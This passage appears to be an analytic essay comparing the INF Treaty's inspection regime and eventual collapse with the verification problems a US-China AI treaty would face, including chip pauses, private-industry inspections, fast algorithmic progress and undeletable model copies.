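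The treaty's complete ban made the inspectors' job easier because a single missile was proof of cheating. With a limit of 500, they would have had to count them all. Fithian's hardwired pause has a similar advantage, since after the changeover any newly made training chip outside the declared preserves would be suspicious.

The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had scheduled. According to the United States, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile in 2008. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014 and left it in August 2019. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of other violations. The resident inspectors had been watching a different factory, and American intelligence found the missile, so the end of inspections alone does not explain why the treaty failed. Trump also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build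 missiles that the treaty denied the United States. An American-Chinese treaty on AI could face the same problem if a third country caught up.

Both governments controlled the production of their missiles, which had no private customers. AI companies have hundreds of millions of users and many trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows that private industry can be inspected. Its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants, and owners can cover equipment or limit access to protect their secrets. But chemical companies don't earn their profits from nerve gas, while an AI agreement might require a company to stop making its most valuable product.

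The INF negotiations took six years, including more than a year when talks stopped because the Soviet Union had walked out. If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, a compute limit that diplomats proposed at the start of six-year talks would be about 700 times too loose by the end. A treaty on AI would therefore need a body that could change the limits quickly, which would give that body more power than the INF inspectors had. The treaty also couldn't eliminate existing models the way the INF Treaty eliminated missiles, because inspectors couldn't be sure that a company had deleted every copy.
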